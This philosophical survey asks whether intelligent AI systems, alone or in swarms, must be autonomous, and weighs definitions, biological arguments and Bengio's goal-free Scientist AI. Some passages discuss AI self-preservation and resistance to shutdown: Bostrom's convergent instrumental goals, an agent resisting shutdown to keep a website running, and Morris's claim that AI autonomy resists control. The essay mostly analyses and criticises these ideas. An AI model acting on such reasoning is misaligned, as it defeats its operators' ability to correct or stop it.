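# Collective autonomy in artificial intelligence, and whether intelligence requires autonomy

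## What autonomy, intelligence and a collective are

Collective autonomy, in artificial intelligence, is the autonomy of a group of AI systems as a unit, rather than of any one system in it. The phrase has established uses for nations and other human groups but no settled meaning for machines. One question is whether anything intelligent must also be autonomous, as some philosophers and AI researchers hold. Another is what it would mean for many AI systems to be autonomous together, and how an observer could tell an autonomous group from a single autonomous system.

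Suppose a company starts a thousand copies of one language model on a Friday evening and gives them a large piece of software to rewrite. Each is an instance, a running copy of an AI model with its own context (the text it is working from) and its own task. The instances post messages to a shared board, split up the work and check one another's results. That makes them a swarm, meaning many AI agents that exchange information and divide work among themselves. No human reads the board until Monday. This example is only slightly idealised. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has described about 1,200 agents in contact with one another during an OpenAI test in July 2026.

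Something in this case acts without supervision for a weekend, but it is unclear whether it is a thousand autonomous agents, one autonomous group, or a company's tool that nobody happens to be watching. It is also unclear whether the models' skill at programming is relevant. The answers depend largely on what "agent", "intelligence" and "autonomy" mean, and each term has several meanings in current use.

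### Agents and intelligence

In the broadest use of the word, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, narrow this to compound software systems that contain one or more models and take actions in some environment, such as fetching a web page or clicking a button. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, treats any AI system with tools that let it act as an agent, and notes that the field has no agreed definition. Ferreira's stricter definition, in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), requires perception, intent, an appraisal of what matters, constraint and feedback, and excludes any system that lacks one of these, however capable it is. The broad use is better for asking whether intelligence brings autonomy with it,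 because a strict definition would settle part of the question in advance.

Definitions of intelligence are just as unsettled. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six, including IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward optimisation and predictive ability, and reports that no definition is widely accepted. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in treating such definitions as more or less satisfactory for some purpose, rather than right or wrong. This report needs a definition that leaves autonomy out, so it uses the ability to solve problems across many kinds of task. This is close to an informal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which describes intelligence as doing well at a broad range of tasks. The definition is vague, and Chen warns that words like "broad" and "complex" allow arbitrary readings.

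The best-known rival definition is less neutral because it includes an agent with goals in the meaning of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, based it on what existing definitions had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also describe intelligence as a property of an individual agent, so a swarm can be intelligent only if it counts as one agent.

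### Four senses of autonomy

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for self and law. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) review the word's uses in robotics and artificial life and find that most share a concern with self-governance. But what self-governance consists of varies so much between uses that four senses need separate names.

Operational autonomy, the sense engineers use, is acting for a stretch of time without human direction. A common definition for software agents requires only that the agent act without direct intervention by humans or other agents and control its own actions and internal state. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) notes that a simple thermostat meets this definition, and Froese and colleagues complain that artificial agents meet such criteria almost trivially. An advantage of this sense is that researchers can measure it, at least roughly,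 by timing an agent. Anthropic timed how long its programming agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Goal autonomy is the pursuit of ends that are the system's own and that nobody else has fixed. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates weak autonomy, the selection of means to an objective that someone else supplies, from strong autonomy, which includes setting the objective, and classes many current systems as weakly autonomous. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, similarly distinguishes machines to which people cede control in some domain, such as self-driving cars, from a fully autonomous agent, which arrives at its own life-plan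 and modifies it in the light of experience. It is hard to say what makes an end a system's own, and Wheeler suspects that an answer needs a theory of the self. The origin of an end can hardly settle the question alone, since people get many of their aims from parents, schools and employers and are still considered autonomous. Bryson doubts that machines have goal autonomy at all and, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a set of conference slides, calls robots that proactively determine their own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth".

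Ferreira uses "autonomous" in a different sense. An agent is autonomous, for Ferreira, when nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf. Where its goals came from is irrelevant. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is therefore autonomous, even though its designers may well have chosen the game and the scoring, while a coding agent working for a developer is "delegated". By the same test, a solicitor is a delegated agent of her client, though she has surely not lost her own goals. The distinction matters for deciding who is responsible for what an agent does, but it describes the agent's standing towards others, whereas goal autonomy is a property of the agent itself.

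Rational self-government is the ability to assess and revise one's own ends in light of reasons. The idea derives from Immanuel Kant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that, for Kant, an autonomous will acts on its own law, independently of outside influences, including appetite. Later philosophers require less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts their conditions into competence (rational thought, self-control, freedom from systematic self-deception) and authenticity (acting on desires that are in some sense one's own). Harry Frankfurt's influential version of authenticity requires a second-order desire, meaning that the person must want her first-order desire to be the one that moves her. The standard objection is that manipulation can produce the second-order desire as easily as the first, and that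 testing the second-order desire against a third-order one starts a regress. However this objection is answered, any plausible account of the basic form of this autonomy must count most adults as autonomous.

Goal autonomy does not suffice for rational self-government. Most animals presumably have goals that nobody gave them but no power to question those goals. Philosophers who object when engineers call vehicles "autonomous" usually have rational self-government in mind. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports their complaint that this confuses autonomy with automaticity. On their view, an automaton follows movements that someone programmed into it, whereas an autonomous being prescribes the rules it acts on. Spiegel herself thinks the boundary is fluid, because learning algorithms already run fairly independently of their programmers. *Artificial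 Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) draws much the same line between self-driven systems, such as a robotic laboratory that runs its own experiments, and agents that govern their behaviour with rules they made themselves.

A system has self-maintenance autonomy when its own processes produce and sustain it. The standard example is the living cell, a network of chemical processes whose products continually rebuild the network and separate it from its surroundings. Biologists in the tradition of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela call this autopoiesis. Present robots lack it because nothing they do builds or preserves them as units. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) grants behavioural autonomy to both robots and organisms, but finds that activity and existence coincide only in organisms. Strictly, a system is either autopoietic or not, though Froese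 and colleagues cite authors who allow degrees, according to how much a system contributes to its own persistence. Varela later dropped the chemical requirement and required only processes that depend on one another for their continued existence and together form a recognisable unit. A social system could in principle meet that condition, and perhaps so could a swarm that restarted its failed instances and paid for its own servers.

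| | Operational autonomy | Goal autonomy | Rational self-government | Self-maintenance autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for years | No: someone sets the temperature | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, for the length of a game | No: it selects moves, but its designers chose winning as the aim | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes, from seconds to hours | In doubt: a user gives the task and the agent chooses the subtasks | In doubt: it can criticise a plan, which may or may not amount to revising an end | No: people supply the hardware, power and repairs |
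| Person | Yes | Yes, on most views | Yes, for most adults | Yes, as a living organism |

The thermostat runs unattended for far longer than the coding agent but can solve almost nothing, so operational autonomy is not a measure of intelligence. The person has all four kinds of autonomy at once. People presumably switch between the kinds so easily when they argue because humans are the only highly intelligent beings anyone has long experience with, and in humans the four are never separated for long.

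Autonomy also has degrees, which a yes or no doesn't show. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose analysis Wheeler builds on, asks how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms emerged from within rather than from an external design, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. On her scheme, a chess program that learned from its own games is more autonomous than one whose programmers wrote every rule, although both would be in the same row of the table.

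### Agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" covers any impetus for action. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without involving its user. They imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums that nobody checks. It has little agency and a great deal of autonomy. Another agent, which can browse, write and run code but stops to ask its user for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy.

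Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy has five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example keeps the model, the tools and the user's request (to understand the economic effect of generative AI in the United States) the same at every level and changes only the design. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the plan and does part of the work. A consultant comments on the agent's plan but can no longer take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or a signature on a consequential step. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Because the same system can be set up at any of the five levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and not an "inevitable consequence" of growing capability.

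Anthropic's figures give this some support. The longest stretches of unattended work grew smoothly across model releases, whereas they should have jumped with each better model if capability alone drove them. Users with under 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving its steps about 20 per cent of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time, so habit and trust evidently matter. The length of these stretches is a rough measure, as the company admits, because a better model may finish sooner. The longest stretches also shortened somewhat after mid-January.

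However, the test of autonomy that Feng and colleagues propose also partly measures capability. It runs an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement step by step until the agent passes some threshold of success. The amount of involvement it needed determines its level of autonomy. A weak agent would need more help than a strong one of identical design, so it would get a lower autonomy rating. A developer can reduce a system's operational autonomy by adding an approval button, but even a perfect measure of that autonomy would leave open whether a developer can also decide that a very capable system will have no ends of its own.

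### Three strengths of "unavoidable"

People who call autonomy unavoidable in intelligent systems may be making any of three claims, and these differ a good deal in strength.

The claim that intelligence requires autonomy may be true by definition. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence already assumes an agent that pursues goals. According to Spiegel, modern philosophers treated intelligence as nearly synonymous with reason, which already includes much of rational self-government. Such a claim is safe, but it won't persuade someone who defines intelligence differently. It may also establish less than its defenders want, because Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require the goals to be the agent's own.

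A more ambitious claim is that autonomy follows from how learning and problem-solving work, regardless of the words people choose or what developers intend. The argument might be that a system that solves long problems has to set itself intermediate goals, and that a system that becomes good enough at this will end up with final goals too. The last step is the contentious one. A single highly intelligent system without the relevant kind of autonomy would refute the claim that intelligence strictly requires autonomy. The weaker claim that intelligence tends to produce autonomy allows exceptions, so supporting or undermining it takes evidence from many systems.

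The weakest claim is that practical pressure makes autonomy likely. Wheeler points out that having a self-driving car would be pointless if it had to consult a human before classifying an object or acting. Anthropic's data on its customers' agents shows something similar. Humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. The company gives two explanations. Step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence anyway. Even strong pressure of this kind can be overridden, as when Uber temporarily suspended its self-driving tests on public roads after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

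Combining four senses of autonomy with three strengths of "unavoidable" gives twelve separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another. For example, there is considerable commercial pressure towards operational autonomy, but it is harder to see who would pay for a coding agent that reconsiders whether to write the software a customer requested.

### The autonomy of a collective

Collective autonomy is autonomy, in any of the four senses, that belongs to a group as a unit. The word applies naturally to groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) introduces even the autonomy of persons with the example of people in a region who claim a right for their group. A group can be independent of two different things.

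External independence is independence from outsiders. In international relations, according to Bryson, a nation's autonomy is the extent to which it controls what happens within its own borders. No nation has complete autonomy, since neighbours affect its costs, its resources and its people's opinions. Internal independence is a group's independence from the attitudes of its own members. Philosophers chiefly dispute this second kind when they ask whether there are group agents, meaning groups that form and act on beliefs and goals attributable to the group itself. A swarm of AI instances left unsupervised for a weekend has external independence for that time, but it has no internal independence if its conduct is just the sum of what each instance would have done anyway.

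A collective's autonomy can differ from that of its members. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI agent, as when a chatbot calls on a specialist medical agent. Every instance in a swarm could therefore have a low level of autonomy, always waiting for another instance's approval, while the swarm as a whole needed no human.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, offer one way to decide what the acting unit is. In a programming system with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, the parts serve only the common goal, so the smallest unit of independent action is the whole system. They contrast such a "hive-mind" with a society, whose members have objectives that they can pursue even against one another. Those objectives can be alike, as when every trader in a market wants profit for itself. By this standard, the thousand instances rewriting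 one piece of software are a single unit. If the company gave each instance a different customer to bargain for, the same thousand copies would meet this condition for being a society of individuals.

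## Arguments that intelligence requires autonomy

Defenders of the claim that intelligence requires autonomy usually start from what a mind is, from what living things have in common, or from what it takes to solve a hard problem. They rarely state their premises one by one, and writing the premises out often shows that "autonomy" changes meaning between the start of an argument and its conclusion.

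### The argument from the definition of mind

Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, define a mind as the control structure of an autonomous agent. Their definition of such an agent comes from a 1997 paper by Franklin and Graesser. The agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and so affects what it will sense later. To have an agenda, an agent must appraise situations by its own motivational system and prefer some of them to others. It also needs a mechanism for selecting actions that bring the preferred situations nearer, though the selection need not be optimal. In numbered form, the argument runs:

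1. Anything with general intelligence has a mind.
2. A mind is the control structure of an autonomous agent.
3. An autonomous agent acts in pursuit of its own agenda.
4. Therefore, anything with general intelligence acts in pursuit of its own agenda.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion appears to be about goal autonomy. How strong that conclusion is depends on what "own" means, which Kugele and Franklin's examples show better than their definition does.

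Kugele and Franklin count reinforcement learning agents as autonomous. Such an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a formula, the reward function, assigns to each state of the environment. For example, a program learning to get out of a maze might receive one point at the exit. If it uses temporal-difference learning, it gradually builds a value function, which estimates for every square how much reward is still to come. Kugele and Franklin call this an explicit agenda, because the program can use its estimates to head for the squares that score highest. A program that uses a policy-gradient method keeps no such estimates. It directly adjusts how likely it is to turn left or right in each square, based on which turns led to reward before, so its agenda is only implicit.

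In both cases, though, a programmer wrote the reward function. Kugele and Franklin describe rewards as the agent's liking or disliking of a state, but if the programmer moved the reward from the exit to a corner, the program would soon "like" the corner instead. The agenda is the program's own only in the sense that it is built into the program and steers it. Goal autonomy also requires that nobody else has set the goal.

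Kugele and Franklin's examples of agents that lack autonomy suggest a stricter view. They include agents that act at random and agents whose agenda a parasite or a disease has subverted. An infected animal may well still appraise situations and act on its preferences, but those preferences now serve the parasite. If it matters whose purposes an agenda serves, then a program that serves its programmer's purposes seems no more autonomous than the animal. Kugele and Franklin could reply that a parasite overrides an existing agenda, whereas a programmer supplies the first one. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes an agent's own agenda its original agenda, whoever chose it.

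One can also reject premises 1 and 2. If intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problem, a program might have it without having a mind in Franklin's sense. Kugele and Franklin themselves distinguish autonomy from the ability to reason "offline", independently of what the agent is currently sensing. They credit IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, with offline reasoning, but leave open what its own agenda might have been. Watson was not a general intelligence, but if reasoning and having an agenda are different things, we need a further reason to think that a more general Watson would have to have both.

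Kugele and Franklin also argue from medical disorders. They believe that people and other animals with reduced autonomy may suffer from anhedonia (a loss of pleasure or of interest in doing things), attentional disorders, or motor disorders such as Tourette's syndrome, which causes involuntary movements. These examples fit their definition of autonomy fairly well, since anhedonia affects an agent's preferences, attentional disorders affect its pursuit of them, and Tourette's affects its selection of actions. They first claim that general intelligence "likely" requires some degree of autonomy, then conclude from these disorders that a complete absence of autonomy is "surely inconsistent with general intelligence".

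The evidence doesn't justify "surely". Kugele and Franklin cite no clinical studies, and people with Tourette's syndrome are not in general less intelligent than other people, so if anything that example shows that autonomy can be reduced while intelligence stays intact. Someone with severe anhedonia may give up chess, but that is different from losing the ability to play it. Even if a total loss of motivation did destroy human intelligence, it would show only that human brains depend on motivation. Similarly, a petrol engine needs spark plugs, but diesel engines run without them. Showing that intelligence itself needs an agenda would require comparing minds of quite different designs, and the minds of humans and other animals are all variations on a single design.

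Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, also include autonomy in a definition, but in a stronger sense. They say a cognitive system must learn from individual experience and use its knowledge flexibly to achieve its own goals. To have its own goals, a system needs internal motivation, a sense of what is valuable for itself, and some way of monitoring its own activity. They describe progress as moving from systems with imposed goals, to systems that choose among several preset goals, to systems that develop new goals and settle conflicts between their motives. The maze program would be at the bottom of this scale. They admit that their definition is not neutral, but defend it by saying that it captures the central cases.

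The conclusion is plausible if "own" is used in Kugele and Franklin's undemanding sense, but it then allows for a general intelligence whose only ends are its designers'. Gomila and Müller's sense would make the conclusion much more interesting, but anyone who doubted the conclusion would also doubt the definition.

### The argument from living systems

Biology, unlike a definition, might explain why intelligence and autonomy go together. In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, a proposal for negotiating with AI systems that people can no longer control, Morris (2025) takes such an explanation from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. In the late 1980s, Kauffman developed a model of how life could arise from lifeless chemicals.

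The model relies on catalysts, which are molecules that speed up a reaction and come out of it unchanged. Suppose molecule A speeds up the formation of B, B speeds up the formation of C, and C speeds up the formation of A, while the surroundings supply the raw materials. No molecule copies itself, but the three keep producing one another. Kauffman calls such a network a collectively autocatalytic set. Morris cites laboratory experiments that support the model.

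The parts of such a network also limit what can happen inside it. In a living cell, for example, the membrane holds together the chemicals that rebuild it. In Kauffman's terms, the membrane is a constraint because it channels the processes around it. A system has constraint closure when its constraints sustain one another and distinguish the system from its environment. For Morris, a system's autonomy is this ability to generate and regulate from within whatever it needs to persist.

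Morris then applies the model to cognition. A minimal cognitive system, on this view, combines constraint closure, adaptive processing of information, and persistence through time. Autonomy lets the system pursue information, information guides its efforts to persist, and only a system that persists can do either. If one of these conditions fails, according to Morris, the others collapse. The argument can be put like this:

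1. A system with constraint closure sustains itself and thereby has goals of its own.
2. An intelligent system must process information adaptively, and it must persist in order to do so.
3. A system can persist and process information adaptively only if it has constraint closure.
4. Therefore, an intelligent system has constraint closure, and with it goals of its own.

The argument begins with self-maintenance autonomy and ends with goal autonomy. Premise 1, which connects them, is more plausible than it may look. Unlike a rock, a cell has a standard of success that doesn't come from an observer, because it can fail at staying alive. Barandiaran and Rama develop a similar account in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treating an organism's goals as temporary stable states in its sensing and moving, which relate as means and ends to the maintenance of the whole. Premise 2 is also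 fairly safe, since any system has to last long enough to finish thinking.

Premise 3 is much weaker. A system can persist because it maintains itself or because someone else maintains it. A coding agent persists because a company pays for its electricity and replaces its broken chips. Morris argues that AI systems still have constraint closure, because they continuously refine a lattice of internal representations that defines their boundaries and lets them form subgoals. But unlike the molecules in Kauffman's sets, which produce one another, these representations do not produce the chips and electricity they depend on. Morris's use of "constraint closure" requires only that a system's internal structure shape what it does, which is also true of a music box.

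Morris adds that anything without this kind of self-organisation is a preprogrammed tool, not "genuine intelligence", and that the three conditions define a cognitive system "axiomatically". This protects premise 3 from counterexamples, but it makes the argument depend on a definition again.

Michael Levin, a biologist whose work Morris relies on, makes a weaker claim. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) gives examples of problem-solving in living things. In one, flatworms are exposed to barium and their heads rapidly disintegrate. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate barium, using only a handful of their tens of thousands of genes, although they had never encountered this problem in their history. Pezzulo and Levin argue that autonomy is a precondition for everything else in organisms, because an organism that could not sustain itself would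 not exist, but they say this does not necessarily hold for artificial systems.

They propose instead to rate systems separately for autonomy, flexibility (solving a given kind of problem in new ways) and scalability (taking on new kinds of problems and new goals). In their view, a generative AI model may be very flexible even though its designers still set its objectives. They think, however, that a system able to change its own goals would scale further. Experiments could test this claim about what helps intelligence grow.

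*What is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) ties intelligence more closely to life. Bruiger argues that intelligence, in biological terms, is the ability to survive. Events matter to an organism because its existence depends precariously on its surroundings, and nothing matters to a machine in this way. In Bruiger's view, unless an AI system is an artificial organism, its intelligence belongs to its makers. Yet a chess program can beat everyone who worked on it, so its skill can hardly be theirs. Bruiger would presumably answer that the makers have automated a skill for their own purposes, as toolmakers always have. This answer is about whose purposes the program serves, and in giving it Bruiger would concede that the program can solve the problem. Defining intelligence as the ability to survive also makes every living thing intelligent, as Bruiger accepts, so the definition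 is little help in working out what a highly intelligent machine would be like.

Bruiger also argues, without relying on the definition, that an animal learns from rewards because it already has needs, and that a reward would make no difference to a system that valued nothing. This is true of a dog trained with biscuits, but in reinforcement learning the reward is a number in a calculation that changes the program's behaviour whether or not the program values anything. Bruiger leaves open whether only agents can have general intelligence, and recommends that engineers build powerful tools rather than agents.

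The same biology can support the opposite conclusion, that no current AI system is intelligent. Jaeger (2023) holds that living systems can set intrinsic goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas algorithms work with target functions that they did not set. If Jaeger is right, as seems likely for current systems, anyone who thinks that intelligence requires self-maintenance must accept this conclusion, however many problems those systems solve.

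A more general objection applies to any argument from living things. Every natural intelligence evolved under selection for survival and reproduction, so intelligence and self-maintenance would occur together throughout nature even if neither depended on the other. Every natural intelligence is also made of cells, but few people conclude that intelligence requires cells.

Bruiger's comparison with flight illustrates the objection, though Bruiger intends the opposite. Bruiger says that birds and aeroplanes have more in common than aerodynamics, because flight also involves an intention to get from one place to another. But the aeroplane flies without this intention, which only its passengers have.

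The objection shows that the correlation is poor evidence for the claim, but not that the claim is false. Intelligent systems that did not evolve would be better evidence, and Morris looks for some. Morris tabulates the cognitive properties of nine kinds of system, from trees and slime moulds to economies, and credits all nine with autonomy. But economies consist of people, who did evolve. Plasmoids, which are self-organising bodies of ionised gas, did not evolve, but Morris marks their learning and problem-solving as uncertain. The only other system in the table that did not evolve is AI, and whether AI is autonomous is in dispute.

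A passage discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* suggests that people would call a brain in a vat intelligent. A respondent objects that this thought experiment misses the reason for thinking that intelligence needs a body, which is that a general intelligence has to respond to feedback from its environment. Even if it does, a system can respond to feedback while others maintain it, as a patient on life support can. The brain's cells would still maintain themselves, so this isn't a pure case of intelligence without self-maintenance, but it does suggest that an intelligent system as a whole needn't secure its own survival.

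Morris also rejects as special pleading the charge that comparing AI systems to organisms is anthropomorphic. Engineers model AI systems on neural networks and human cognition, train them on human knowledge and expose them to vast numbers of people. Morris argues that it is therefore inconsistent to dismiss emerging similarities, such as an impulse towards autonomy and self-preservation, as projections. On this view, people reject evidence if they call a pattern a mere metaphor when it appears in systems made of very different materials.

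This is a fair reply to someone who rules out such similarities in advance, but it doesn't support the claim that intelligence requires autonomy, and may even weaken it. If AI systems seek autonomy because they learned from humans, a system that learned from something else might not. The reply also doesn't address the objection from selection, which applies to trees and slime moulds as much as to people.

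### The argument from problem-solving

Selection would not explain away a connection that held for anything able to solve hard problems, whatever its origin. AI safety researchers often discuss such a connection under the name of consequentialism, by which they mean choosing actions for their predicted effects, not the ethical theory. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised dialogue between the blogger Raemon and the researcher John Wentworth, opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that consequentialism "deeply permeates optimization". Raemon admits that the idea is slippery and that Yudkowsky's attempts to explain it have not quite succeeded. One way to spell it out is:

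1. A highly intelligent system can solve long and unfamiliar problems.
2. To solve such problems, a system must choose subgoals and steer its search towards them.
3. Whatever chooses subgoals and steers towards them pursues goals.
4. Whatever pursues goals has ends of its own.
5. Therefore, a highly intelligent system has ends of its own.

The arithmetic of search supports premise 2. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 10 possible moves at each step. Someone who tries sequences blindly faces 10²⁰ of them. If the same person can recognise a useful intermediate result after every fifth step, they face four searches of 10⁵ sequences each, or 400,000 in all. Gomila and Müller identify this kind of combinatorial explosion as the main obstacle to using knowledge flexibly. The reduction depends on picking good subgoals, which is a large part of being good at hard problems.

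Premise 3 is open to doubt. Kugele and Franklin mention robots by Rodney Brooks that run many simple reactions in parallel, without central control, yet appear goal-directed. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those with a mechanism that stores a goal from those that only appear to have one. However, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. Still, a system that works on one problem for weeks has to keep track of what it is trying to achieve, so premise 3 probably holds for demanding tasks.

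The main difficulty is with premise 4, because a system can choose means without having ends of its own. Suppose a driver asks a satellite navigation program for a route to Leeds. The program picks a route via Sheffield and changes it when a road closes. Nobody told it to go to Sheffield, so in a sense that goal is the program's own. But Sheffield is only a means of reaching Leeds, and if the driver chooses Cardiff instead, the program drops Sheffield at once. An end of the program's own would survive a change of instructions. Pezzulo and Levin start from a definition of intelligence attributed to William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", which also leaves open who fixes the goal.

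One defence of premise 4 is that some subgoals are useful for almost any end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called these convergent instrumental goals, and staying in operation is the standard example. An agent tasked with keeping a website online can't do so after being shut down, so it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Morris goes further and calls preserving one's own existence and autonomy one of the "fundamental cognitive prerequisites" of intelligence. That doesn't follow from its usefulness, since money is also useful for almost any project and people without it can still think. If Bostrom is right, a capable agent may resist interference to achieve an end that somebody else gave it. It would then have gained operational autonomy against its operators' wishes, which could be dangerous, but not goal autonomy. Bostrom also holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very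 intelligent system could in principle have almost any end, including one that its designers chose.

Another defence uses coherence arguments, which aim to show that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. Someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea can end up with the original tea and three pence poorer. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, against the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that such arguments reveal a pressure on systems to act consistently to make certain favoured outcomes more likely. This pressure falls short of a requirement, and other pressures may oppose it. A system can also consistently pursue outcomes that someone else favours, as a good stockbroker does for her client.

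Open-ended work supports premise 4 better. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant in the exchange imagines an AI system that completes a six-month machine-learning research project using roughly the methods a human would. It would have to identify an objective, break it down, plan, test its ideas, and revise its plans and objectives. Such a system might investigate why a program fails and find two unrelated faults, only one of them worth studying. At that point it is hard to say whether the system is choosing means or ends, and revising an objective in light of evidence looks a little like rational self-government. Bruiger points out that finding and defining worthwhile problems is a different skill from solving them. Those who count finding and defining problems as part of intelligence will find premise 4 more attractive.

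Even here, the system revises the question in light of what its employer wanted to know, and the employer can reject the revision. The work gives the system no obvious interest that would outlast the project. The speaker who imagines the six-month project accepts that it requires some goal-directedness, but considers it a shaky step from there to a system that optimises one fixed goal in all contexts.

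### Where the sense of autonomy changes

The argument from problem-solving shifts at premise 4 from claims about means to a conclusion about ends. The earlier premises show that a capable system needs latitude in choosing its means. This is a good reason to give it operational autonomy, since a person who had to approve every subgoal would be doing much of the problem-solving. In Kugele and Franklin's argument, the shift depends on the word "own". Their examples show that an agent needs an agenda that steers it, but "own" also suggests that nobody else chose the agenda.

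Morris uses "autonomy" in more than one sense. He starts with chemical networks that sustain themselves, moves on to systems that generate and pursue their own goals, and ends with the claim that autonomy "inherently resists containment and control". But a system that sustains itself can still be easy to control, as living cells in laboratory dishes are, and the agent with the website shows that a system can resist control without sustaining itself.

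Morris defends treating the senses of autonomy together. Independent goal-setting, deception and self-preservation look the same from outside, Morris argues, whether or not the system has any inner sense of agency, so the distinction between "philosophical" and "operational" autonomy does not matter for AI safety. But where a system's goals come from does matter, even though inner experience may not, because the source of the goals can affect what the system does. If the website's owner decides to take the site down, an agent that resisted shutdown only for the site's sake has no reason left to resist, while an agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake still does.

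## Arguments that intelligence can exist without autonomy

An agent that keeps a website online for its owner has a goal, even if the goal isn't its own. Anyone who denies that intelligence requires autonomy can go further and describe an intelligent system with no goals, which would lack both goal autonomy and rational self-government. They can also describe a system that pursues its goal skilfully but never evaluates whether the goal is worth pursuing. That system would lack at least rational self-government.

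### A scientist without goals

The most detailed proposal for a system without goals comes from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. In *AI Scientists* (2023), Bengio suggested modelling AI on an idealised scientist who develops theories and answers questions but leaves others to act on the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turned the suggestion into a design called Scientist AI.

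Scientist AI's designers divide agency into three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the things a system can do to its surroundings. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can think but not move, has none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program that estimates which animal a photograph shows has no such preference. It would acquire one if its programmers artificially gave cats twice the weight of dogs. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its designers aim to eliminate goal-directedness, and they reduce affordances to little more than stating probabilities. They think removing one pillar would prevent most of the dangers of agents, but they restrict two in case one restriction fails.

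The design has two parts. One, the world model, generates theories about what caused the observations it has received and weights them by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The prior, P(theory), is higher for simpler theories and halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. P(data | theory) is the probability of the observations if the theory is true.

The other part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Ideally, it would take a weighted average of every theory's predictions. Suppose two theories explain how some patients reacted to a drug. One is two bits shorter, which makes its prior four times as large, but the observations are twice as probable under the longer theory. The shorter theory gets a weight of two thirds and the longer theory one third. If the risk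 of liver damage is 1 per cent under the shorter theory and 31 per cent under the longer one, the inference machine answers 11 per cent. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would answer 1 per cent.

Nobody can list every theory, so neural networks approximate these calculations. The inference machine can learn largely from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on one page although playing it well takes a large neural network. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried such methods only on short theories in specialised domains.

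Several features of Scientist AI's design are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. A language model that learns to continue human text may pick up human aims. Scientist AI would instead record that someone wrote a sentence, and treat the truth of the sentence as one possible cause of their writing it. Its training would use a fixed dataset and never reward an answer for its effects. It would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask about an imaginary world in which nobody reads the answer, so that an election forecast, for example, could not come true by influencing voters. Scientist AI would also assign lower prior probability to longer theories. Adding a hidden agenda would lengthen a theory, and ten extra bits would cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024.

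Scientist AI would still have to direct its search for answers. To judge a mathematical conjecture, for example, it might sketch a proof and then check each step. Defenders of the argument from problem-solving could call each step a subgoal, but such a subgoal concerns only which statement to examine next, so it gives the system no preference about anything outside the calculation.

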